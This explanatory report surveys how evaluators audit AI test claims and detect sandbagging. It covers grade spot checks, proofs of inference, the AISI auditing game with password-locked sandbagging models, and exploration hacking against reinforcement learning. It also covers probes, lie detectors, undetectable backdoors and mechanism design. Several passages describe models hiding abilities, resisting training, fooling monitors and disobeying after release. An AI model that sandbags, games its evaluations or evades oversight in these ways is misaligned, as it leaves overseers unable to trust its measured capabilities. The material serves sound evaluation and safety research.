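For yes-or-no grades with $\gamma=0$, this is just the share of answers on which the graders disagree.

The auditor must now count mismatches. An honest developer's marks will differ from the auditor's at a rate of at most $\kappa$. If a false claim passes the check on the average, the rate must be at least $g-\kappa$, since disagreement between the graders can account for only $\kappa$ of the discrepancy. The auditor can distinguish these rates only if $g-\kappa>\kappa$, so the gap must be more than twice the average disagreement. The table, which ignores sampling error, shows the number of checks needed for a gap of 4 points and a 1% chance of error either way.

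| Average disagreement | Mismatches if the developer is honest | Mismatches if the claim is false | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | at least 4% | 113 |
| 1% | at most 1% | at least 3% | about 1,000 |
| 1.5% | at most 1.5% | at least 2.5% | about 4,200 |
| 2% | at most 2% | at least 2% | no number is enough |

More evaluations can't help when the developer's and auditor's graders disagree too much. Suppose the developer claims that 90% of answers are harmless, the auditor's own grades give 87%, and the graders may disagree on 2.5% of answers. By the developer's standard, the true figure could be 89.5%, which the audit should accept, or 84.5%, which it should reject. The auditor would see the same grades in both cases. Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol works for yes-or-no grades when the gap is below twice the disagreement.

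For ratings on a scale, the auditor can count a mismatch with probability equal to the difference between the two scores, so a difference of 0.2 counts one time in five. Another version of the protocol ignores differences of up to $\gamma$, which reduces the auditor's work about twentyfold in an example where the scores never differ by more than 0.1.

These protocols assume a limit on how often graders disagree but don't check it. A developer who persuades the auditor that graders often disagree can hide more false marks, so the auditor should measure disagreement beforehand on answers that the developer didn't choose. If graders disagree on 10% of answers, the gap has to be more than 20 points, which is too wide to check a claim that 5% of a model's answers are harmful. The certificate concerns the average under the developer's grading, so an auditor who finds that standard too lenient should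 object before the audit starts.

### Accuracy, harm and fairness as averages

The same audit works for any measure an evaluator can express as an average of yes-or-no marks, such as accuracy, where each mark records whether an answer is right, or a harmful-output rate, where it records whether a grader considers the answer harmful. The audit also works for an average rating, because the auditor can draw a random threshold for each answer and record whether the rating reaches it.

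Measuring fairness usually requires several averages. Suppose an auditor wants to compare how often a model refuses medical questions in English and in Swahili. For each language, the developer reports the share of all records that are in that language and the share that are both in that language and refused. Dividing the second share by the first gives the refusal rate. Comparing two groups therefore requires four averages, and equalised odds, a stricter fairness measure, requires eight.

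Estimating a rate within a small group requires much more precise figures. If 5% of all records are in Swahili and 2% of all records are both in Swahili and refused, the Swahili refusal rate is 40%. But if each figure could be off by 1 percentage point, the rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 75%. A generator that produces only Swahili questions solves this problem.

An average can also hide rare failures. The auditor can certify how often a model changes its answer after a random rewording of the question, but some particular rewording may still change the answer every time. The certificate is therefore weak evidence of how the model would respond to an attacker who searches for such a rewording.

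### Checking that users get the tested model

A certificate applies to one fixed model, so an updated model needs a new audit. The guarantee no longer holds if the developer trains the model on the test questions. The product's name is not enough to identify the model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which an identifier did not specify which configuration a security claim referred to. A developer could also serve a well-behaved model to auditors and a different one to users.

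Several methods compare a suspect service with a trusted copy of the model. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, uses the claimed model's weights to calculate how surprising each returned text would be if that model had written it. The method adjusts for the provider's settings, then counts the texts that remain very surprising. On 26 honest services running two open-weight models, it gave false alarms in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. When a provider secretly answered 10% of 200 requests with another model, the method detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings.

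The method can fail badly, however, when the substitute is very similar to the model it replaces. In another setting, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform. The method never detected it at a 10% substitution rate and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%. The difference between two releases could easily matter to an evaluator, for example if a developer had added safeguards to only one of them.

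Other methods don't need the weights. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares the distribution of outputs about one word long with that of a trusted service, such as the developer's official one. *KBF* (2026) also uses the official service as its reference. These methods help against dishonest resellers, but not when the developer is the suspect. An auditor could instead record a reference during the evaluation. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) does something similar for coding agents by comparing new runs with earlier records of their actions and file changes. But the auditor's reference is trustworthy only if the developer served the right model when it was recorded.

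*Trust from afar*, a 2026 ICML paper, tests how well an auditor's challenges detect altered versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Detection depended more on the choice of challenges than on the type of alteration. A system that switched models could pass challenges made of repeated tokens, but one mixed challenge exposed it. A model with a backdoor passed every ordinary kind of challenge but failed a single question designed around its trigger. Auditors who don't know the trigger can't count on finding such a question. The paper concludes that no statistical test can by itself rule out switching during an audit, because a developer that recognises the auditor's requests can send them to the right model.

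### Proofs of inference

The developer can prove which model produced an answer. It first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that those weights produced that answer to the question asked. A language model's computation is mostly matrix multiplication, which the sum-check protocol can verify. For other operations, the developer proves that each input and output appear together in a table of allowed pairs. If users can ask for proofs against the same commitment, the developer can't secretly give them a different model.

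Checking such a proof takes between milliseconds and seconds, but producing it is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a system that needs close to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. *Sable* (2026) reports producing proofs 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token than that system, partly because of faster hardware. Unlike the older system, Sable doesn't hide the model's weights.

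Spot checks make slow proofs more practical because the developer has to prove only the answers that the auditor selects. Even if each answer needed just one 15-minute proof, proving 26,492 answers would take about nine months on one machine, while proving 459 would take about five days.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reduces the proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only part of the calculation. The developer commits to all the network's intermediate values. The auditor then follows a random path from the output back to the input and checks each value along it against the correct weights. Checking isolated values works less well, because differences between models tend to appear only in the later layers.

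This method is meant to catch a developer that uses a substantially different model. In experiments with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, several natural ways of forging the intermediate values failed, but others might succeed. The basic version also reveals some information about the model.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves randomly chosen sections of the calculation. For TinyLlama, a small model, the researchers divided the calculation into 47 sections and always proved the first and last. Proving these two and five of the other 45 took 22% of the time needed to prove all 47. A developer that falsified only one of those 45 sections would escape detection about 89% of the time. An auditor would therefore need about nine times as many spot checks as with a full proof to keep the same error limit.

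*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes sampled proofs for commercial models running in their normal number format. Earlier full proofs usually cover a version of the model converted to integers, whose answers can differ from those of the version people use. But with Song's default settings, a provider can skip just under half of the computation or replace just under half of the generated tokens and still pass. Lowering both limits to 10% makes a proof require about 6.6 times the resources.

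Song chose the defaults to catch providers who save money by running a cheaper model. These defaults are much too loose for an evaluation, because changing a single token can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output from the guarantee. An auditor who suspects that the developer altered individual answers needs a full proof or must run the model on a trusted computer.

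### Certifying a sandbagged score

Suppose a model could score 50% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge but deliberately scores 28%, just below a threshold of 31%. The developer truthfully reports 28%. The auditor's spot checks confirm the marks, and a proof of inference confirms that the committed weights produced the wrong answers. Both checks are correct about how the model behaved on the test, but they don't show that it can't do better.

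The audit catches a developer that lowers the score by marking right answers as wrong, but not one that trains the model to give wrong answers, because those answers are correctly marked as wrong. To find the hidden ability, the evaluator has to bring it out another way, such as by training the model further.

A certified high score doesn't have this problem and still supports a lower-bound claim, with the usual precautions against leaked answers and outside help.

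A developer can also keep an honest model's score low by giving the model a poor prompt or too few tools. The auditor should therefore set the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts, along with the grading rule, before anyone draws the test questions.

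## Supporting the claim that a system lacks an ability

An audit can confirm that a model scored 28% on a test of dangerous knowledge. A developer that wants to release the model with lighter safeguards has to claim that nobody could get it to do much better. A model that exactly imitates a weaker one cannot be distinguished from it by behaviour, so more test questions will not support this claim. The evaluator needs evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation.

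An evaluator with access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can read or disturb its internal calculations. If allowed to train the model, the evaluator can try to bring out an ability that it does not show. The evaluator can also compare what the model reports with records it cannot alter. Giving the model incentives for full effort may help too, but the evaluator may not know whether it responds to them.

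### Removing sandbagging and detecting it

Elicitation is any attempt to bring out a system's full ability, whether by better prompts, better tools or further training. If training on a few correct answers raises a model's score from 28% to 50%, the evaluator should base the safety decision on the higher score. They don't need to know whether the model was hiding the ability, had previously been given a poor prompt, or learned something new.

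Detecting whether a model is hiding an ability is harder than eliciting the ability through training, because a detector must catch the models that hide abilities without flagging the honest ones. Elicitation only has to ensure that no model performs below its real level. If the training teaches an honest model something new, the evaluator will overestimate what the model could do before, and the developer may apply safeguards that weren't strictly needed. That error is safer than underestimating the model, and anyone else who can train the model could teach it the same thing.

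Detecting sandbagging still matters for other reasons. An evaluator who knows that a model sandbagged has grounds to distrust the rest of its work. Without a way to detect sandbagging, it is also hard to check that elicitation has removed it.

### The AISI auditing game

Taylor, Black and colleagues tested both approaches in a contest at AISI (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, December 2025). A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of which sandbagged. A blue team of the same size had to work out which models sandbagged, and on which of five tests. The tests covered reasoning, programming, science questions, hacking exercises and tic-tac-toe.

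The red team password-locked its sandbaggers, training each to imitate a weaker model unless its input contained a particular piece of text. With the password, each sandbagger had to score at least ten percentage points higher on at least one test, which proved that it was hiding an ability and had not lost it. The honest models could be at most five points worse than the models they were made from, but the red team could make them behave oddly to attract suspicion.

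After a trial game with simpler models, the final game had two phases with the same five models:

| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Working time | 160 person-hours | 80 person-hours |
| Permitted methods | Reading transcripts, trying prompts, reading the models' internal states | Also training, with up to 16 correct worked answers |
| Models classified correctly | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Tossing a coin for each model would give 2.5 correct answers on average. The blue team also stated a probability that each model was sandbagging. To win, it had to give every sandbagger at least 90% and every honest model at most 50%, so it probably exaggerated these probabilities.

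| Model | What the red team had made | Blue team's estimate after phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | A sandbagger that imitates a much smaller model on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | A sandbagger on the hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | An honest model that overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | An honest model that sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
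| Yew | An honest small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In phase one, the blue team relied mainly on transcripts and prompts. Cedar's mistakes looked just like those of the small model it imitated, and the team said that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". It distrusted Yew, a copy of the small model with extra layers that did nothing, even though the organisers had supplied the small model as a trusted reference. The team expected a larger model to be more capable, so ordinary weaknesses, such as repeating a failed command, looked deliberate.

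Prompts were no more reliable. The team tried sixteen system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's question), including Bible verses, and looked for models that improved by a surprising amount. Many prompts helped honest models just as much, and Cedar improved less than Yew. The team caught Oak after its hacking score rose by eight points, but the method also raised several false alarms.

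### What one correct answer could do

In phase two, the blue team trained the suspect model repeatedly on a single worked solution from a stronger model and kept the version with the highest score, doing this separately for each test it had time for. Cedar improved most on the tests where it had been sandbagging most, and ended up scoring higher than it had with its password.

The team ran out of time before it could train Oak on the hacking exercises, and it wrongly lowered its estimate for Oak. When the team did this training after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points. Oak's password raised the score by only 13 points, so the gain from training was a poor measure of Oak's hidden ability.

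A single correct answer restored full performance in both sandbaggers, but it sometimes raised honest models' scores too. Baobab gained ten points on the science questions, which kept it under suspicion, and the trusted reference model gained ten points on part of the reasoning test. In tic-tac-toe, one demonstration brought most models close to 100%, because the computer opponent always played the same way and a model could copy the winning moves.

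Training on correct answers from one test did not always reveal an ability measured by another. Training Cedar on a science question raised its hacking score by 17 points, but Oak, which sandbagged only on hacking, hardly improved at it when the researchers trained it on other tests. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not help with either sandbagger. An evaluator who lacks correct answers for the ability being tested therefore can't assume that training on another task will reveal it.

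Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training for now, but are cautious about their results. Password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for reasons of their own, since a real sandbagger might adapt to the attempt. In other respects the game may have been too hard, because the red team trained underperformance directly into the models, which then had no need to reason about it. A model that has to work out when to hold back might reveal this in its written reasoning.

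Both sandbaggers in the final game were derived from Llama-3.3-70B, and all the tests had clear right answers. With so few models and only one blue team, success rates from the game aren't reliable. Even if the two sandbaggers were a random sample of possible ones, a method that works on only 22% of sandbaggers would succeed on both about 5% of the time.

### When correct answers are scarce

For very hard tasks, such as open-ended research, people may be unable to supply correct answers. The evaluator can then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This requires a way to score attempts and a model that sometimes produces a good one.

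Suppose training samples 16 attempts at each question. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, there is a 56% chance that at least one is. If a model holds back so consistently that each attempt has only a 0.01% chance, the figure falls to 0.16%. Almost every group of attempts then gets the same score, so training has almost nothing to reinforce.

Researchers call this kind of resistance exploration hacking. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed that it is possible. They deliberately trained a 14-billion-parameter open-weight model to underperform on biology and programming tests. Reinforcement learning recovered much of the hidden ability in weakly trained versions, but strongly trained ones resisted it. In one biology experiment, training rewarded right answers, yet the model got worse under test conditions while improving elsewhere.

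Training on correct examples worked where reinforcement learning had failed. In the biology experiment, ten training steps raised accuracy from 80% to 98%. On the programming tasks, about 100 steps were enough even for the strongly trained version. The researchers selected the programming examples from a smaller model's best work, so the teacher doesn't always have to be stronger than the model under test.

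Other models could also recognise the resisting models from their outputs. Jang and colleagues expected these countermeasures to work because their models reasoned explicitly about underperforming and had learned to underperform through narrow training whose effects are easy to disrupt. They warn that stealthier models might evade them.

The researchers also looked for signs of this behaviour in leading models that nobody had trained to resist. Some reasoned about suppressing their exploration when they had enough information about their training, and did so more often when they discovered the information in their surroundings than when the researchers put it in the prompt. These models could make such plans, but their weak tendency to act on them held them back. The tests did not measure whether any of them could resist real training. As of April 2026, models can learn to resist reinforcement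 learning, but this study does not show one doing so successfully of its own accord.

Combining the two kinds of training may help when supervision is poor. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* tested supervisors that could not fully check answers in mathematics, science and competitive programming. Training on examples followed by scoring could still reliably restore the performance of models deliberately trained to sandbag. The Decoder's article on the study notes that the tasks were short and had a single step, while a long research project would offer far more chances for subtle sabotage. The method also requires that the model can't tell training from real use, because otherwise it could do its best in training and hold back afterwards.

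Training of any kind has to cover the conditions under which the model hides its ability. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) built small models that failed mathematics problems whenever the prompt mentioned an audit. Training one of them on 50 correct solutions, with prompts that did not mention an audit, did not restore the ability. Its score under audit conditions went from 4% to 1%.

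Training can also succeed for a reason that won't carry over to other models. *An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning* describes models that sandbagged because their system prompts told them to. Training restored their performance by making them worse at following system prompts in general. The same training might have no effect on a model that sandbags for another reason, so its success here only weakly supports an upper-bound claim about such a model.

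### What the other methods assume

Several methods need fewer correct answers or none, but each makes its own assumption about how the model hides its ability.

| Method | What the evaluator needs | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Training on correct answers | Permission to train, and answers to tasks of the same kind | The model learns from the answers and doesn't resist |
| Soft prompts | The weights, and examples of the wanted behaviour | Some input unlocks the ability, and the search finds it |
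| Weight noise | The weights | Noise disrupts the hiding before it destroys the ability |
| Editing internal states | The weights, and a condition in which the model answers honestly | The edit reaches the part of the calculation that does the hiding |
| Internal probes | Internal states, and labelled honest and deceptive answers | Deception looks the same inside the model during the test as it did in the labelled answers |
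| Consistency across paraphrases | Only the answers | A hiding model contradicts itself more than an honestly weak one |

A soft prompt is a list of numbers that takes the place of words in the model's input. A program adjusts these numbers step by step to bring out a chosen behaviour while leaving the weights alone. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, uses the length of the list to measure how far a model is from that behaviour:

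$$C(M,D,T)=\min\{n : L(M,D,n)\le T\}.$$

Here $L(M,D,n)$ is model $M$'s remaining error on the tasks in $D$ with a soft prompt of length $n$, and $T$ is the largest error the evaluator will accept. In one experiment, a model with 410 million parameters had to repeat a single word or word fragment indefinitely. A soft prompt of length 4 reduced its error from 19.8 to 0.0003, so the behaviour was very easy to elicit.

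A soft prompt is less likely than training to add a new ability, because it leaves the model's weights fixed. But the search for a soft prompt can get stuck, as Nordby acknowledges, so Nordby's claim that a model can't hide an ability from the same kind of optimisation that trained it is too strong. Nordby's experiments used small models, none of which was sandbagging.

Adding noise to a model means making small random changes to its weights. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reports that ordinary models get worse as the noise increases, while sandbagging models often improve before getting worse. Mahran suggests that sandbagging depends on a small part of the input or weights, and that noise therefore disrupts it before disrupting the ability itself. The evidence is strongest for models instructed to underperform, where the improvement was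 significant in all 17 combinations of model and test.

Noise worked less well on the models in the auditing game. Taylor and colleagues compared each model's best score at any noise level with its score without noise. For models instructed to sandbag, the best score was typically about twice as high. For Cedar and Oak, it was 9.4% higher on average where they were sandbagging and 3.8% higher where they were not. Starting from a score of 40%, these increases would give 43.8% and 41.5%, a difference too small to identify a sandbagger with any confidence. Taking the best of many noisy runs also raises scores by luck. A model that averages 50 out of 100 would get about 58 in the best of ten independent runs.

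Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, recorded a model's internal state on 40 questions, both when it answered honestly and when it sandbagged. They used the average difference to find a direction associated with sandbagging. Then, while the model was sandbagging, they reset its internal state along that direction to the honest value.

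The timing matters because a language model processes its input in layers. An edit in an early layer can fail because later layers write the signal to sandbag again, and an edit in a late layer comes after the answer is already set. Between these points, one edit restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs on three small models. The median recovery was 96% of the gap between the sandbagging and honest scores. At that rate, a model that scores 20% when sandbagging and 80% when honest would score about 78% after the edit. The edit failed on models whose lock changed many layers at once. Tan and colleagues restored the ability in those models by giving them the stored internal traces of their password.

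An auditor would have trouble using the first method, because it requires examples of the model answering honestly on the ability in question. An auditor who had those examples would already know that the model has the ability. The method is more useful for studying how sandbagging works than for showing that an unfamiliar model isn't sandbagging.

### Probes and lie detectors

A probe is a small classifier that scores a model's internal state for a property such as deception. In the auditing game, probes gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests, which was better evidence than anything in its transcripts. But they also reacted to the double negatives that the red team trained into Baobab and Oak. The blue team had no way to correct for this and largely ignored the probes.

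Probes also can't prove that something is absent. If a probe gives different scores in two situations, the model's internal states must differ, but Mahran proves that the states can also differ in ways the probe doesn't measure, which leave the score unchanged. A low deception score is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the probe has reliably detected deception in models that hide the same kind of ability.

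In July 2026, 19 teams competed in Aletheia's Quest, a contest to detect lies told by models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. In its retrospective, EleutherAI, a research group that led for most of the month, measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

The group's best text-only method had a small trusted model answer each question itself and then judge the suspect model's reply. It reached an AUC of 0.926. Adding information from inside the suspect raised this only to 0.945. Each of the five probes the group tested gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies on at least one dataset.

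In one experiment directly relevant to hidden abilities, the group chose 60 trivia questions that a model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then gave every question the same reply, which said that the model didn't know the answer. Three judges could distinguish the false denials from the true ones to some extent, with AUCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Just checking whether a judge could answer the question gave an AUC of about 0.82. Language models learn from similar texts, so if one can answer a question, another is more likely to answer it too.

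This helps only with abilities that the trusted model also has, which are rarely the ones that worry evaluators of the most capable systems. It can also mislead, as a similar inference did when the blue team expected Yew to outperform a smaller model. EleutherAI adds that most lies in the contest were false statements of fact, which a judge can check without knowing the suspect's goals. A deliberately poor solution to a research problem may contain no false statements.

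Methods that use only a model's answers are the easiest for an outsider to apply. Soopal and colleagues call C³, which looks for inconsistent answers to reworded questions, the strongest current detector of this kind, although they did not test it. A model that hides its ability clumsily may contradict itself, but a model that closely imitates a weaker one will be about as consistent as the one it imitates.

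Asking the model whether it sandbags is even less reliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to ordinary models. Llama-3.1-8B falsely confessed on 6 of them, Llama-3.3-70B on 3, and three other models on none.

Detectors that work at first may also stop working. In one experiment by Soopal and colleagues, a text-based detector's AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.560 after they adapted the sandbagging model to it. Their probes, trained to distinguish a sandbagging model from the original, also flagged about 99% of examples from models with harmless extra training, so they were detecting the extra training rather than sandbagging. A fair test of a detector needs both honest models with similar training and sandbagging models built by people who know how the detector works.

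### Evidence the model does not control

An evaluator usually has several sources of information about a model, such as its answers, its written reasoning and a log of the commands it ran. Mahran calls these sources channels and proves a limit, the redundancy bound, on what a model can hide by controlling one of them. For example, a model that has to find and report a weakness in a practice server controls its report, but the server keeps its own log.

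| What happened | Truthful report | Server log |
|---|---|---|
| The model missed the weakness | "Not found" | No attack |
| The model found the weakness but left it alone | "Found" | No attack |
| The model found the weakness and used it | "Found" | Attack |

If the model used the weakness but reports "not found", the evaluator will notice, because no situation in the table combines that report with an attack in the log. But if the model found the weakness and left it alone, the evaluator will believe a report of "not found", because the log is the same as if the model had missed it, and only the report could distinguish the two cases.

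In general, let $s$ be what really happened and $s'$ what the model wants the evaluator to believe. Write $s\equiv_U s'$ if all the channels the model doesn't control give the same readings in both cases, and $s\not\equiv_j s'$ if truthful readings on the channel it does control would differ. The model can pass off $s$ as $s'$ exactly when

$$s\equiv_U s'\quad\text{and}\quad s\not\equiv_j s'.$$

A model can use a channel it controls to hide only what the other channels don't reveal. Adding a channel helps only if it distinguishes situations that look the same in the others. For example, a second log of the same attacks would add nothing, but a record of the files the model opened might show that it had found the weakness.

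The bound holds only if the evaluator checks the channels against each other and the model's manipulation of one channel does not change the readings on the others. A model's written reasoning is a poor second channel because the model writes it along with the answer. Mahran cites an experiment in which researchers told models to sandbag while a monitor read their reasoning and answers. The monitor approved 2–6% of successful attempts when the models did not know about it and 16–36% when they did.

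When a test gives the model tools, the bound is a good guide to what the evaluator should log. It is less useful for plain questions, because a model can choose a wrong answer without the choice appearing in any log. For these questions, a probe can serve as another channel, to the extent that the model can't shape the internal states the probe reads.

### Locks that nobody can find

A dishonest developer may be able to hide an ability better than a model could on its own. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that whoever trains a classifier can give it a secret way of changing its answers (a backdoor) that no efficient test will find. The proof relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce, and assumes that nobody can break the cryptography.

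The result applies to any such model when the evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. For some specific training methods, the backdoor stays undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. Here, the dishonest trainer can use the prescribed method and data and tamper only with the random numbers.

The theorem is about classifiers and a malicious trainer. It does not show that a language model would develop such a backdoor by itself, and its stronger version does not cover how developers train language models. It also does not settle whether training on correct answers would bring out an ability that someone had locked in a language model. The blue team restored Cedar's performance without finding its password.

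Still, inspecting a finished model is not guaranteed to reveal every lock. An evaluator who suspects the developer needs evidence about how the developer trained the model, including where the random numbers used in training came from.

### What developers do in 2026

In their safety reports on recent models, OpenAI measures how far a model underperforms when told to, and Anthropic monitors for sandbagging. These checks are useful, but they don't establish an upper limit on a model's ability. Astra scored about 16 points lower when told to underperform, but that doesn't limit how much a model could hide if it had learned to do so. Monitoring that relied on suspicious text would have missed a model like Cedar.

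Haroen and colleagues compare a model's scores with and without a note about a dangerous ability, and they also train the model on invented documents meant to make it believe the note. A lower score with the note would then show that the model is willing to sandbag, but not whether it sandbagged on any earlier test.

OpenAI did not need an upper bound for Astra's biological abilities, because it kept the stronger safeguards in place. A developer can do the same whenever the evidence for a low score is too weak. It then does not have to establish an upper bound, but the safeguards may turn out to be unnecessary.

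### Wording the claim

A developer that wants lighter safeguards should first test its elicitation method on locked copies of the same model, preferably prepared by an independent red team. If the method restores the hidden ability in all 30 copies tested, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it fails on less than 10% of locks of that kind. A model that is really sandbagging may hide its ability in a different way, so this result supports the assumption that the method works but does not prove it.

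The evaluator then applies the method to the tested model in several ways and reports the highest score. Suppose they train five copies and give each one 400 new tasks. If a copy's true success rate is above 30%, Hoeffding's inequality gives it less than a 1% chance of scoring 22% or lower. The evaluator makes the claim only if every copy scores that low. Trying more copies therefore does not raise the risk of a false claim, whereas trying more prompts does raise it when the claim is a lower bound.

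The final statement could read as follows:

> The evaluator trained five copies of the model on correct answers to tasks of this kind, using the same prompts and tools as in the final test. Each copy then attempted 400 new tasks, and the best copy solved 22%. If any copy could solve more than 30% of such tasks, the chance of a result this low would be below 1%. The evaluator therefore concludes that a team of ten with the model's weights and six months could not raise its success rate on such tasks above 30%. This conclusion rests on four assumptions. The first is that the model learned from the correct answers and did not resist the training. In support of this, an independent team hid an ability in 30 copies, and the same method restored it in all of them. The second is that nobody hid the ability in a way that this method cannot reverse. The evaluator found no sign of this in the training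 records but cannot rule it out. The third is that nobody within those limits of staff and time has a much better way to bring out or add the ability. The fourth is that the tasks resemble the real activities that the safeguards are meant to prevent. The conclusion applies only to the tested weights, and it no longer holds if the developer trains the model further or someone finds a better elicitation method.

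## Making honest performance the system's best choice

An upper-bound claim based on training still assumes that the model did not resist the training. Evaluators can instead arrange the consequences so that even a model willing to lie would be worse off holding back than performing honestly. Economists call this mechanism design and use it for auctions and tax audits, where people have private information and reasons to misreport it.

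The approach works only if the evaluator roughly knows the model's goals. The threat of retraining won't deter a model that is indifferent to it. The model must also recognize that its score affects what happens later. If it doesn't, threats and promises won't affect it, although it also has no strategic reason to sandbag.

The model also has to believe that the evaluator will keep their promises. Suppose an evaluator promises that a model will lose nothing by revealing a dangerous ability. Once the model reveals it, the safest decision may be to restrict the model anyway, and a model with enough foresight will expect that. The evaluator therefore needs to make a binding commitment in advance, such as a published rule that a third party enforces.

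### Random audits of stated competence

The simplest design asks for a claim and checks it some of the time. Suppose overstating an ability gains 1 if nobody checks and costs 4 if an audit exposes it. If audits happen with probability $q$, the expected gain from overstating is

$$(1-q)\times 1-q\times 4=1-5q,$$

which is negative when $q$ is above 1/5. The evaluator can leave most claims unchecked and still make lying unprofitable. But they have to know the stakes. If overstating gained 100 instead of 1, they would have to audit more than 96% of claims.

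Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, work out how few audits are enough. In their example, students who want high grades report their own scores on a home exam, and the teacher can call some of them in to retake it under supervision. The grading method must make honesty at least as good for each student as lying, whatever the other students do. It must never give an honest student less than their real competence, and no grade may fall below $-\xi$.

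Competence runs from 0 to 1, and the teacher picks a cutoff $\gamma$. Anyone who claims $\gamma$ or less gets the grade $\gamma$ without an audit. The teacher audits a higher claim $\hat t$ with probability

$$\frac{\hat t-\gamma}{\hat t+\xi}.$$

The student gets the grade they claimed unless an audit contradicts it, in which case they get $-\xi$. With these probabilities, a student who falsely claims a grade above the cutoff gets $\gamma$ on average, and an honest student always gets at least $\gamma$. With a cutoff of 0 and a penalty of 4, the teacher audits a claim of 1 with probability 1/5, as in the first example.

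A higher cutoff means fewer audits but less accurate grades. With a cutoff of 0.5 and no negative grades, the teacher audits a claim of 0.9 about 44% of the time, and everyone below 0.5 gets 0.5. Allowing a penalty of 4 reduces that audit rate to about 8%. Meir and colleagues prove that no method meeting their conditions can beat this family of methods on both accuracy and the number of audits. For the distribution of SAT scores in 2022, auditing 20% of students would keep the average overgrading below 5% of the grade, even without negative grades.

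This assumes that an audit reveals a student's exact competence. If competence means a success rate, an honest student can do badly in the audit by chance, and a fixed penalty would punish them for it. One of the paper's solutions is to audit a claim $\hat t$ with probability $\hat t$. The grade is $\tfrac14+\hat t$ without an audit and $2s-\tfrac34$ after one, where $s$ is the audited score. A student with true success rate $t$ then expects a grade of

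$$\hat t\left(2t-\tfrac34\right)+(1-\hat t)\left(\tfrac14+\hat t\right)=\tfrac14+t^2-(\hat t-t)^2,$$

which is highest when the claim is true. At a true rate of 60%, an honest claim brings 0.61 on average, while claiming 90% or 30% brings 0.52. The drawbacks are more frequent audits and grades that can be too high by up to a quarter of the scale.

### Whether audits deter understating

Both methods deter understating as well as overstating, but only because students want high grades. A student who understates gives up part of the grade, and failing an audit on purpose lowers it further. A model that wants a low grade can deny an ability and then deliberately fail the audit, so that the audit appears to confirm the denial.

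To deter such a model, the evaluator has to audit denials by some means other than a second test, for example by training the model on correct answers. Suppose a model that falsely denies an ability gains 1 if the lie goes undetected and loses 4 if it is exposed, and training exposes a hidden ability half of the time. The evaluator must then audit more than 2/5 of denials to deter lying. If training exposes only one hidden ability in ten, lying remains the better choice even when every denial is audited. In AISI's auditing game, training also raised some honest models' scores, so a penalty based on such increases would sometimes punish honest models.

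### Evaluation results as a menu

The evaluator can try to remove a model's reason to deny its abilities, instead of auditing the denials. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) treats a rule that ties release conditions to test scores as a menu. A model that can control its score can choose the conditions attached to any score within its real ability.

Let $U_t(s)$ be the value, to a model with ability $t$, of the conditions attached to score $s$. Honest performance is the model's best choice if

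$$U_t(t)\ge U_t(s)\quad\text{for every } s\le t.$$

The value of permissions to the model has to include what it could do with them after release by disobeying its instructions. A model might score low to get wide permissions and then use them for something the developer forbade. Bergemann and colleagues call this a double deviation, and a menu that deters only scoring low may not deter scoring low and then disobeying.

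Suppose a capable model values light restrictions at 10 and strict ones at 4, and the developer imposes strict restrictions only after a high score. The model gains 6 by scoring low. The developer could change the menu in several ways:

- Impose strict restrictions whatever the score. The model then gains nothing by sandbagging, but less capable models face restrictions they don't need, and the score no longer affects the decision.
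- Add something worth at least 6 to the model when it scores high. A weak model can't claim this by lying, because it can't reach the score.
- Keep checking after release, and shut down any model that turns out to have hidden an ability. If shutdown is worth 0 to the model, sandbagging stops paying once these checks catch it more than 60% of the time.

In theory, the designer can attach any reward to any report. After release, however, the developer would have to find something that the model values and that is safe to give, and then deliver it.

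### When permissions are the only reward

Bergemann and colleagues also study a developer that can only set an upper limit on the model's actions, such as a spending limit. Suppose a model makes purchases for a company, and the right amount to spend is equally likely to be anything from \$0 to \$100. The model knows the right amount but prefers to spend more. The loss is the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

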